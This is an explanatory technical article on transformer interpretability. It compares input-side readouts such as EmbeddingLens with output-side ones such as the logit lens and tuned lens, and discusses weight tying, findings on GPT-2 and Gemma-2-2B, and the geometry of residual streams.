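# Comparing transformer hidden states with input embeddings

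## Embeddings, hidden states and two ways of reading them

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives each word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It turns each piece of the input into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then changes that vector step by step, and the final version determines the prediction. Researchers call the vectors along the way hidden states. Their contents result from training rather than design, so interpretability researchers try to work out what information a given hidden state contains.

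One way to interpret a hidden state that takes little computation is to translate it back into words. A transformer has an input table that turns words into vectors and an output table that turns vectors into word scores. Most methods use the output table to list the next words that score highest for a hidden state. The alternative is to use the input table to measure how closely the hidden state still resembles a word's input vector. The two methods can give different words for the same hidden state, and explaining why requires tracing the path from input to prediction.

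### From token to prediction

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which some of this research began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The input embedding matrix, $W_E$, has one row of $d$ numbers for each token. In the largest GPT-2, $d$ is 1,600. For each token $t$ in the text, the model looks up the matching row, $e_t$, which is called the token's input embedding. This row becomes the starting vector $h_0$ at that position.

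Some models alter the row before the first layer. The original transformer, from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), multiplies the embeddings by the square root of $d$. At its width of 512, this makes them about 23 times longer without changing their direction. GPT-2 adds a vector that encodes the position, which does change the direction, so even before the first layer a GPT-2 state is not exactly a row of $W_E$.

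Each layer then computes an update from the current vector and adds it on:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The update $F_\ell$ has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Since every layer adds to the vector and none replaces it, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out as the input embedding plus everything the layers have contributed so far:

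$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a channel between layers. Each layer reads its input from the stream and adds its output back. On this account, the input embedding stays in the sum, as does anything a layer adds, unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do remove earlier information, by writing the negative of what they read. They also avoid calling the vector an "embedding" after the first layer, because the stream at one position often holds information about other tokens. The architecture therefore doesn't determine how much of the input embedding is still visible after ten or thirty layers, which has to be measured.

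After the last layer $L$, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$z = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\, W_U$$

$W_U$ has one column $u_t$ for each token. The score for token $t$, called its logit, is the inner product of the normalized state with $u_t$, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 normalizes the state with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries and rescales the result, while many newer models use RMSNorm, which only divides the vector by its root mean square, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$. Both usually then multiply each dimension by a learned scale factor.

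The hidden state at position $i$ starts as the embedding of token $i$ and must end as a prediction of token $i+1$. In the text "the cat sat", the vector at the position of "cat" starts as the embedding of "cat", and after the last layer it should give a high score to "sat". This holds for every position, not only the last one, because the training loss adds up the prediction errors at all of them (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025).

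In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist inferred from this offset that the more layers a model uses to process something that looks like token $i$, the fewer it has left to turn it into token $i+1$. We would therefore expect a hidden state to look less like its input in later layers, so a falling resemblance does not indicate a problem.

A vector can resemble its input embedding and also predict the next token, so the trade-off is not strict. Elhage and colleagues show this with a transformer that has no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. The score for token $j$ after token $i$ is then $e_i \cdot u_j$. The best such a model can do is approximate bigram statistics, meaning how often $j$ directly follows $i$. In one of their examples, the unchanged embedding of "Barack" can produce a high score for "Obama". The same direct path exists in every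 deeper transformer, where $h_0$ is one term of the sum. Despite its name, the unembedding $W_U$ does not undo $W_E$, and Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting it to.

### Weight tying

Some models use a single matrix for both jobs. Weight tying means setting

$$W_U = W_E^{\top}$$

so that a token's row in the input table is also its column in the output table. Press and Wolf recommended this in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), when language models were mostly recurrent networks. The original transformer shares its matrix in the same way, and so does GPT-2.

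Models tie the two matrices partly to save parameters. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the embedding matrices account for 73.4% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, a very small open research model, and about 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Several recent families accordingly tie the matrices in their small models but not in their large ones. In the *Ministral 3* (2026) family, the 3-billion-parameter model has tied matrices and the 8- and 14-billion models do not. The stated reason is to keep the embeddings from dominating the parameter count. With a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens and a width of 3,072, each matrix has about 400 million parameters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the 4-billion model as tied and the 8-, 14- and 32-billion models as untied. Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3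 keep separate matrices.

The first detail to check when reading a model's hidden states is whether its input and output embeddings are tied. In a tied model they are the same vectors, so comparing a hidden state with one set or the other can give different results only if the scores are computed differently. Tying also constrains the direct path from the input embedding to the output, because the score for token $j$ after token $i$ becomes $e_i \cdot e_j$, which is the same in either order. Leaving normalization aside, a tied model without layers would have to score "Barack" after "Obama" exactly as high as "Obama" after "Barack", and the layers of a real model have to correct for that. In the trained models that Lopardo and colleagues examined, the shared matrix resembles an output table more than an input table.

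### Reading a state from the output side

The post by nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, still the best-known output-side readout. The model's last steps turn the final hidden state into scores, and the logit lens applies those same steps to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain the assumption behind the logit lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The model's true output is $\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell + \text{all later updates})\,W_U$. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) uses the same method, with RMSNorm, on Huginn, a model with an unusual design that applies layers recurrently.

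But zero is a somewhat arbitrary stand-in. If the later layers add a similar amount every time, the model may come to rely on it as a constant. The directions that carry information can also drift from one layer to the next, so the output table no longer fits an early state. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model in the style of GPT-3, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens was off by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even after averaging over many texts. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by less than a hundredth of a bit on the same measure.

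Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The model stays frozen. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity, which leaves the state unchanged, and then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the gap between two probability distributions) between the lens's output and the model's final output. The target is the model's own prediction, whatever word follows in the text. That makes sense for tracing how a prediction forms, but is less suited to questions about the input. Training does not reward keeping token $i$ visible, so the state may still contain "cat" even if it is missing from a tuned-lens readout.

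A newer output-side method, the Jacobian lens, uses a measured correction instead of a trained one. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers compute how a small change in $h_\ell$ would change the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones, and average this over many prompts. They then multiply $h_\ell$ by the resulting matrix before applying the usual normalization and $W_U$. The top tokens are those the state tends to promote at any point from that position on, which may include words well beyond the next one.

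### Reading a state from the input side

The simplest input-side readout goes by the name EmbeddingLens in the work of Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, call it EmbedLens and define it as follows:

$$\mathrm{EmbeddingLens}(h) = \operatorname{TopK}_i\left(\frac{h \cdot e_i}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert}\right)$$

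The fraction is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and row $i$ of $W_E$. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths do not affect it. The method needs no training and works on a hidden state from any layer.

Both groups study visual tokens, the vectors that a model makes from image patches and feeds to its language part in place of word embeddings. Fan and colleagues explain that the output table is unsuitable for their purpose because it cannot separate a meaning that was already in the vector when it entered the language model from one that the model's layers added later. Ordinary text poses a similar problem. If the logit lens returns "cat" at the position of "cat", the result could be a remnant of the input or a prediction that "cat" comes next.

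EmbeddingLens is not the only way to use $W_E$. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, present a visualization tool that divides a state by its root mean square, multiplies it by either $W_E^{\top}$ or $W_U$, and applies softmax. The input table thus gets the treatment that the logit lens gives the output table, with inner products in place of cosines. The tool can also blend the two tables according to depth:

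$$W^{(\ell)} = \left(1 - \tfrac{\ell}{L}\right) W_E^{\top} + \tfrac{\ell}{L}\, W_U$$

The reasoning is that early layers tend to be easier to interpret with the input table and late layers with the output table. Linear interpolation between the two is a convenient choice, and the actual shift across a model's layers may not happen at a constant rate.

Under the different names, most of these methods do the same thing. Krojer and colleagues reduce EmbeddingLens and the logit lens to one procedure of three steps:

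1. Score the hidden state against each vector in a set of reference vectors.
2. Keep the $k$ vectors with the highest scores.
3. Return the labels of those vectors, which here are vocabulary tokens.

What remains is a handful of choices.

| Readout | Reference vectors | Score | Normalization | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | rows of $W_E$ | cosine | lengths of both vectors cancel | none |
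| Input decoder of Brunello and colleagues | rows of $W_E$ | inner product | root mean square, state only | none |
| Logit lens | columns of $W_U$ | inner product | the model's final normalization, state only | none |
| Tuned lens | columns of $W_U$ | inner product | the same, after the correction | $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer |

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of matrix. An inner product scales with the length of the reference vector, so a token with a long vector can rank first even if its direction is a poor match for the hidden state. Cosine similarity avoids this because it ignores length. Dividing the hidden state by its root mean square multiplies every score by the same factor, so their order does not change. The mean subtraction in LayerNorm and the learned scale factors can both change the order.

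Krojer and colleagues note two limits of EmbeddingLens and the logit lens. The labels are single tokens, often only fragments of words, and the reference vectors stay the same at every layer even though the hidden states change. Their own method, LatentLens, instead compares a state with hidden states from real sentences. A third limit is that even a random vector has $k$ nearest tokens, so a plausible word among them proves little without a baseline.

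### A worked example

Suppose a model has two dimensions and two tokens, with separate input and output tables, and the hidden state at the position of "cat" is $(0.9, 0.4)$.

| Token | Input vector | Output vector | Input cosine | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.914 | 0.4 |
| sat | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.406 | 1.3 |

The length of the hidden state is $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.985$. Both input vectors have length 1, so the input cosines are $0.9/0.985 \approx 0.914$ for "cat" and $0.4/0.985 \approx 0.406$ for "sat". Without normalization, the output scores are $0.9 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$ for "cat" and $0.9 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.3$ for "sat". Softmax then gives "sat" a probability of about 71%. The same hidden state can therefore be correctly read as "cat" using the input vectors and as "sat" using the output vectors.

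The two readings disagree because the model's input and output vectors differ, not because one reading uses cosines and the other uses inner products. Cosines with the output vectors are 0.406 for "cat" and 0.933 for "sat", so "sat" still scores highest. If this model tied its output vectors to its input vectors, the output scores would be 0.9 for "cat" and 0.4 for "sat", and both readings would return "cat".

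The state is the sum of the original embedding, $(1, 0)$, and what the layers added, $(-0.1, 0.4)$. Of the 1.3 points for "sat", the embedding contributes 1.0 and the layers 0.3. The embedding therefore makes the vector look like "cat" and also supplies most of the score for "sat", much as with "Barack" and "Obama". Real models seem to allow similar double readings. Brunello and colleagues observed that in models with separate tables, the input token and the output token often coexist in the hidden states throughout the stack.

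### Alignment, recovery and use

The claim that the model "remembers" the word "cat" combines three questions, and later evidence supports different answers to them. A cosine of 0.914 is therefore not proof of the claim.

Whether a hidden state points in the same direction as the input embedding is a geometric question. EmbeddingLens tests this directly, using either the cosine between the two vectors or the rank of the true token among all the others.

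A hidden state can preserve token identity, the information about which token stood at a position, without aligning with that token's input embedding. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 except that each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. No information is lost, but comparing the rotated vector with a fixed embedding table gives nonsense. In the example, a quarter turn changes $(0.9, 0.4)$ to $(-0.4, 0.9)$. The cosine for "cat" drops to −0.406 and that for "sat" rises to 0.914, so EmbeddingLens returns the wrong word. Anyone who knows about the turn can reverse it and recover "cat". To find information stored in altered forms, researchers train probes, small models that learn to recover a chosen fact from hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues,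 2025) takes a mathematical approach and proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that high probing performance does not mean that a model relies on the probed information for its main task, and proposes removing the information to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the example, removing the direction $(1, 0)$ from the state leaves $(0, 0.4)$. Both tokens then score 0.4 and the preference for "sat" is gone, so this model did depend on the part that looks like "cat". If the output vectors were instead $(0, 1)$ for "cat" and $(0, 2)$ for "sat", the model would still predict "sat", by 0.8 to 0.4, and EmbeddingLens would give the same input-side readout, "cat" at 0.914, but removing $(1, 0)$ would not change either token's score.

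Barez and colleagues caution that removing information from a real network can also fail to show whether the network used it. The model's behaviour may stay the same because the model holds a second copy elsewhere or reaches the same answer by another path.

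## Direct comparison of hidden states with input embeddings in language models

Comparing a hidden state with the embedding matrix requires no trained decoder, so any resemblance lies in the vectors themselves. Two studies that made this comparison appear to contradict each other. In 2020, nostalgebraist reported that GPT-2 drops its input tokens after a single layer, but softened the claim when readers objected. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 26 layers, switch from resembling the input token to resembling the next token only around layer 17.

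### The first claim about GPT-2

The plots in *interpreting GPT* come from the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output layer, the logit lens can show the probability of either the next token or the input token at each layer. When applied to the input embedding itself, the lens puts almost all of the probability on the input token.

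To compare whole distributions, nostalgebraist used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and becomes large when $q$ gives very little probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. The first plots showed KL(final || layer), with the model's final output as $p$ and the reading at each layer as $q$. The value was very large for the input embedding, dropped sharply after the first layer and then declined smoothly. The top tokens in the early layers almost never matched the input. Nostalgebraist had expected early layers to look like the input and late layers like the output, with a gradual shift in between. The plots instead suggested that the input disappears immediately and GPT-2 works with predictions from then on.

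The post also considers whether an input token like "plasma" might persist undetected as a description of the kind of word that follows it. Nostalgebraist doubted this, partly because each layer would have to learn the mapping separately and because the earliest readings were often strange words such as "Garland" instead of naive guesses at the next word.

A reader called Gurkenglas pointed out a problem with the measure. KL divergence is not a distance. It changes when $p$ and $q$ swap places, and it does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Being close to the final output therefore doesn't make a layer far from the input. An invented example with three tokens, at the position of "cat", shows how misleading the first plots could be:

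| Reading | cat | sat | ran | KL(final \|\| reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.01 |
| After layer 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Final output | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0 |

The divergence falls from 6.01 to 0.44 in the first layer, but "cat" is still the top token after that layer. The divergence starts high because the input embedding gives almost no probability to "sat" and "ran". Any layer that spreads the probability out will reduce the divergence sharply, whether or not the input token remains easy to find. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the first layer does most of the conversion from input to output.

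### Measuring from the input side

Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, suggested measuring from the other end, with KL(input || layer). Here $p$ is the distribution from the input embedding, which is close to certain about the input token $t$. Nearly every term in the sum vanishes, leaving

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{input} \,\|\, \text{layer } \ell) \approx -\ln q_\ell(t)$$

where $q_\ell(t)$ is the probability of the input token in the reading at layer $\ell$. In the example, the exact value after layer 1 is 0.90 and the approximation gives 0.92. A reading that treated all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens as equally likely would score 10.8.

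Nostalgebraist added these plots to the post, along with the input token's rank among all tokens by probability. The jump after the first layer remained but was far smaller than before. Both sets of plots used a colour scale that ended at 30. KL(input || layer) never reached that value, whereas the earlier measure had gone well beyond it.

The ranks show a similar pattern. The input token quickly lost first place, but its rank often stayed in the hundreds or thousands. Rank 500 out of 50,257 is within the top 1%, but a list of the ten most likely tokens would omit it. The early impression that nothing looked like the input was therefore correct only for the top of the ranking.

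Some tokens kept a much better rank than others. The most striking case was "plasma", in a short text that explains what people mean by the word and then repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". At the first mention, the input token kept an unusually good rank through the network. At the second, GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but only in its very last layers. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them.

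The post contains evidence against a simple version of this idea. In a passage about GPT-3, the tokens "G" and "PT" were poorly preserved at their first appearance, although later positions could not have copied them from anywhere else. Three commas in the same passage followed very different paths, so a token's identity alone doesn't determine how long it stays visible. All of this evidence comes from coloured plots of a few passages. The plots correct the claim that the input vanishes, but they don't measure how quickly GPT-2 tokens fade on average.

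### Gemma-2-2B, layer by layer

Lys and colleagues wanted to find the depth at which hidden states begin to reflect the next-token target more than the input token that the residual connections carry forward.

Gemma-2-2B also has tied matrices, so they could use the logit lens to look for both tokens. They first decoded each layer's state in a passage from a Wikipedia article about the Fourier transform. The passage includes the words "musical chord into the intensities of its". The readings at the first three positions were:

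| Layers | At "musical" | At "chord" | At "into" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | musical | chord | into, or a start-of-text marker |
| 7–9 | musical | chord | AnchorStyles, These |
| 10 | musical | chords | itself |
| 11 | musical | itself | AddTagHelper |
| 12–13 | musical | itself | lenker |
| 14–17 | musical | itself | Thefe, lenker |
| 18–20 | musical | into | individual, separate |
| 21–26 | instrument | into | its |

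At "chord", the top decoded token is first the input token, then "itself" for several layers, and finally the correct next token, "into". At "musical", the input token stays on top until layer 20. At "into", fragments that look like program code replace the input token after layer 6. Lys and colleagues describe three regimes, in which the state decodes first to the input, then to nothing meaningful and finally to the next token or something similar.

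They then repeated the measurement on 1,000 random sequences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each layer they counted how often the input token was among the five highest-scoring tokens, and did the same for the next token. The switch came around layer 17, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

That figure doesn't show how common either kind of match is, because matches with the next token can overtake matches with the input token while both are uncommon. In the Fourier passage, six of the seven input tokens were no longer the top match by layer 11, and only "musical" still was at layer 17. A top-5 count includes matches that the single words in the table leave out, but the passage still suggests that many tokens become hard to read well before the average switch.

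Lys and colleagues looked for the token that came next in the text, which is not always the one the model predicts. At "musical", for example, the last layers decode to "instrument", a sensible guess, but the text continues with "chord". A state fully aligned with the model's prediction would count as a miss there. The next-token curve therefore reflects both the model's accuracy and how far its states have moved towards an output.

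### Cosines and projections in three models

A top-5 count treats a token in fifth place as a match and one in sixth place as a miss. To avoid this cutoff, Lys and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each state and the embeddings of the two tokens. A further measure placed the state on the line from one embedding to the other, with 0 for the input token and 1 for the next token. With $e_i$ and $e_{i+1}$ as the two embeddings, the standard formula for such a projection is

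$$p(h) = \frac{(h - e_i)\cdot(e_{i+1} - e_i)}{\lVert e_{i+1} - e_i\rVert^2}$$

For the state $(0.9, 0.4)$ from the earlier worked example, with "cat" at $(1, 0)$ and "sat" at $(0, 1)$, the result is $0.5/2 = 0.25$, so the state is a quarter of the way from "cat" to "sat".

The middle of this scale is ambiguous. Suppose the model had a third dimension and a state pointed only along it, at $(0, 0, 1)$. The state would be unrelated to either token, but its projection would still be 0.5. A rise from 0 to 0.5 can therefore mean that the state has lost the input without gaining the next token. This is a real concern because many of Gemma's middle layers decode to neither token. The cosines help identify such states, because both would be close to zero.

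The continuous measures supported a transition near layer 17 in Gemma-2-2B. The transition occurred at other depths in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, but the overall pattern was similar. This is evidence that the late transition doesn't depend on the top-5 cutoff and isn't specific to Gemma.

The evidence is firmer for Gemma because its input and output embedding matrices are tied. For the other two models, Lys and colleagues refer to input and output token embeddings without specifying the matrix. This matters if a model is untied, because a state could be compared with the next token's row in $W_E$ or with its column in $W_U$, and training pushes the final state only towards the column.

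Raw cosines are also hard to compare between models. The forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* reports an informal check in which the average cosine between pairs of input embeddings was 0.960 in the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo and 0.225 in GPT-2 Small. A cosine of 0.3 with the right embedding would therefore be low for GPT-Neo but above average for GPT-2 Small.

### Related measurements in other models

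Several other studies bear on the late switch, though most measure something slightly different. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, looking only at the output side. The plain logit lens ranked the model's final prediction first about 1% of the time in roughly the first fifth of the layers, 3–10% in the long middle phase, and 30–50% in the last fifth.

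This agrees with a late move towards the output in Gemma, but it doesn't mean that prediction starts late. With a trained correction for each layer, Lombardo and colleagues could recover the final token at about 20–33% of positions after one layer. Information about the next token was present early, but in a form that the output matrix could not decode. The layer-17 switch likewise marks a change in direction, and prediction may well begin earlier.

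Lombardo and colleagues also found that each layer's update was nearly at right angles to the existing state. This suggests one way a state could become less similar to its input embedding while still containing it. If the updates are also at right angles to the embedding, and their sum is about 1.7 times as long as the embedding, the cosine between state and embedding drops to 0.5 even though the state still contains the whole embedding.

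Comparisons between layers also show a gradual loss of resemblance. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, a token's states have high cosine similarity in neighbouring layers and lower similarity in layers further apart. The comparison excludes the first token, which behaves differently, and starts only after the layer where that difference emerges. It therefore can't rule out a sudden change at the very start, where GPT-2 showed its jump.

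In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) trained a linear probe to recover the token before the current one from each hidden state of a 12-layer Transformer. The probe's loss rose abruptly from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so this information became much harder to recover in the last two layers. Because the probe required training and targeted the previous token, the result concerns stored context and can't confirm how many layers the input token itself remains detectable for.

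*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) directly compares hidden states with the embedding matrix in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions and learns to fill in masked words. The version used had 12 layers and further training to classify film reviews. For each hidden state, the researchers found the embedding with the highest cosine similarity. At the word "ashamed", the closest match after layer 9 was still the embedding of "ashamed". After layer 10 it ranked second to a marker that separates pieces of text, and by layer 11 it had left the top five.

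By the last layer, most positions in the review decoded to markers or to unrelated words, especially "scenery". Conti and colleagues attribute this to the extra training, which adapts the last layers to sorting reviews. Their layer-by-layer list covers only one word in one review, but it shows that next-token prediction isn't the only reason a state can stop resembling its input, because the resemblance can also fade in the late layers of a model that doesn't predict next tokens.

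### Why GPT-2 and Gemma give different pictures

Part of the disagreement comes from nostalgebraist's first measure, KL(final || layer), which made the change after the first layer look much larger than it did from the input side. The corrected plots leave a narrower claim to explain: GPT-2's input tokens often fall to ranks in the hundreds or thousands soon after the first layer, while Gemma's often stay at or near the top for several layers.

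| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 26 |
| Matrices | tied | tied |
| Text | a few passages | 1,000 Wikitext sequences, and one passage in detail |
| Test for the input token | KL divergence and rank | top-5 match, cosine and projection |
| Main change | quick loss of first place, often moderate ranks afterwards | switch to the next token near layer 17 |

The top-5 threshold is unlikely to explain this. It is stricter than requiring a token to rank in the top thousand, and Gemma's early layers meet it in the example, while many GPT-2 tokens would not. A different threshold could still move the switch away from layer 17. Lys and colleagues addressed this possibility with continuous measures, but only in the three newer models.

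The choice of text might contribute to the gap. Nostalgebraist's commas show how much the result can vary within a single passage, so an average over many sequences could look quite different from a few examples. Neither study ran both models on the same text with the same measure. Counting top-5 matches for GPT-2 on the Wikitext sequences would show how much of the gap remains.

If a gap remains, differences between the models probably explain it. Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so the same readout can behave differently from model to model. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each token embedding, whereas Gemma handles position inside attention. Nostalgebraist did not account for the position vectors, and their effect on the early jump is unknown.

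*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of GPT-2 Small, offers a more specific explanation. Earlier work had found that the first MLP's output often matters more to later calculations than the original embedding. To test whether the model still needed the embedding after the first MLP, the researchers subtracted it from the residual stream just after that MLP had added its output. The average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

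In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP seems to write a new version of the token, after which the model no longer needs the old one. If the new version points in a different direction, the original row of $W_E$ will stop being the best match for the hidden state almost immediately, even though later layers still have the token's identity. That would produce the jump that nostalgebraist saw. But the deletion test used the smallest GPT-2 and nostalgebraist's plots used the largest, and neither result shows whether Gemma has a similar first layer.

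Weight tying may partly explain why GPT-2's hidden states move away from the original embedding. *Copy Suppression* notes that when a token's input and output vectors are the same, an unchanged embedding tends to predict that the token will repeat. The paper discusses this as one speculative reason for attention heads that suppress copying, and observes that such heads also exist in untied models. Tying can't fully explain why input tokens stop being visible early, since Gemma-2-2B is also tied and its input tokens stay visible for longer.

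### Training with weaker residual connections

Lys and colleagues suspected that the leftover input could interfere with prediction in later layers. To test this, they trained GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters and 12 layers on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of filtered web text. They reduced the part of the state that passes straight through a layer:

$$h_\ell = \alpha\, h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

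With $\alpha = 1$, this is an ordinary layer. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the direct path, which made training worse, so the method only weakens that path.

In one set of runs, they weakened the connection at a single fixed layer and tried all 12 positions. Only the first layer gave a consistent improvement in validation loss. In another version, the model learned where to apply the reduction. It began with equal weight on every layer and gradually concentrated on the last, which had been the second-best choice among the fixed positions. The table gives the accuracy of the unmodified model and the points that each change added:

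| Test text | Unmodified accuracy | Gain with fixed layer | Gain with learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 28.46 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| LAMBADA | 32.99 | +0.39 | +0.53 |
| OpenWebText | 34.74 | +0.10 | +0.76 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.87 | +0.11 | +0.32 |

The learned gate did best on all four test texts. The gains are small, and the table doesn't show variation between training runs, so it is hard to judge how reliable they are. The consistency across texts is encouraging, but all four scores in a column may come from the same trained model.

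The choice of layer is harder to explain. The best fixed position was the first layer, while the learned gate chose the last. If the problem were input information that persists past the switch, one might expect the best place to intervene to be near the switch, at around layer 8 of 12. Lys and colleagues don't resolve the difference. In their conclusion, they describe fixed cuts as helpful late in the network, which conflicts with their finding about the first layer.

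Writing out the sum shows that the two interventions do quite different things. If layer $m$ has the weakened connection, the final state is

$$h_L = \alpha\left(h_0 + \sum_{k<m} F_k\right) + \sum_{k \ge m} F_k$$

A cut at any layer multiplies the original embedding $h_0$ by $\alpha$. At the first layer, it directly shrinks only the embedding, and every later layer receives a weaker copy. This fits the GPT-2 Small result, where the model did slightly better without the embedding after its first MLP.

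At the last layer, everything except the final update shrinks. The model then normalizes the state, which removes any common scale, so this is equivalent to multiplying the last update by $1/\alpha$. The gain there may come from giving the last layer more influence, in which case it would be little evidence about whether leftover input is harmful. Lombardo and colleagues found that updates grow sharply towards the end of the models they studied, by up to ten times, so training could plausibly favour a stronger final update.

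In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) made the opposite change, training models in which every layer receives fresh information about the input token. Alongside the usual embedding, these models have several extra tables with a vector for each token. Every layer adds a weighted mixture of these vectors to the state, and can learn to add almost nothing. At sizes from 350 million to 1 billion parameters, these models also did better than standard ones on language modelling and other tasks.

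Jaiswal and colleagues argue that standard models can lose the distinction between tokens that appear in similar contexts, such as two different years. If so, more token information in later layers could help. But the extra tables also add parameters and give rare tokens more training signal, so the gains can't be attributed solely to keeping the input available. These gains and the results of Lys and colleagues together make it difficult to claim that input information in later layers is generally good or bad.

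A third approach keeps the information but stores it separately from next-token prediction. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers with one stream that stores context for later positions and another that predicts the next token. They report an average improvement of 2–3 percentage points on downstream tasks. Kim used separate sets of layers for the two tasks, with the prediction layers reading from the finished context stream through attention. With compute and non-embedding parameters matched, this design had a lower loss than a standard Transformer at all four sizes tested, by 0.042–0.079 nats per token.

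Two of Kim's control experiments come closest to the question that Lys and colleagues raised. In the first, the prediction layers continued from the finished context stream, as the upper layers of an ordinary Transformer do, instead of starting with a fresh vector. This raised the loss by 0.025 nats per token. In the second, the prediction layers started from the same placeholder vector at every position, with no embedding of the current token. The loss barely changed, from 2.801 to 2.805. Each control was a single training run, but they suggest that the prediction stream in this design works better without the accumulated context in its starting vector, and that including the current token's embedding there makes little difference as long as attention can retrieve the necessary information.

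## How vector geometry affects similarity to the input embedding

How to interpret the cosine between a hidden state and an input embedding depends on how long the layers' updates are and how the embeddings are arranged. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a cosine as low as 0.1 can be enough to pick the right token out of a vocabulary of 50,000. In GPT-Neo, though, two embeddings chosen at random have a cosine above 0.9, so a value that high isn't evidence of a match.

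### Why the cosine falls

GPT-2 normalizes the input to each attention and MLP step, whereas the original transformer normalizes the result, a difference that *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) sets out. Normalizing only what a layer reads leaves the residual stream as a plain sum. After any layer of such a pre-normalization model,

$$h = e + u$$

where $e$ is the input embedding and $u$ is everything the model has added since. In GPT-2, $u$ also includes the position vector. The equation doesn't hold exactly in the original design, which rescales the whole sum at every layer.

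Suppose $u$ is at right angles to $e$ and $k$ times as long. Then $h \cdot e = \lVert e\rVert^2$, because $u$ contributes nothing to the inner product, and by Pythagoras the length of $h$ is $\lVert e\rVert\sqrt{1+k^2}$. The cosine is therefore

$$\cos(h, e) = \frac{\lVert e\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert\sqrt{1+k^2}\,\lVert e\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

For $k = 3$ this gives 0.316, and for $k = 9$ it gives 0.110. In both cases the sum still contains the whole embedding, and the cosine is low only because the rest of the vector is long.

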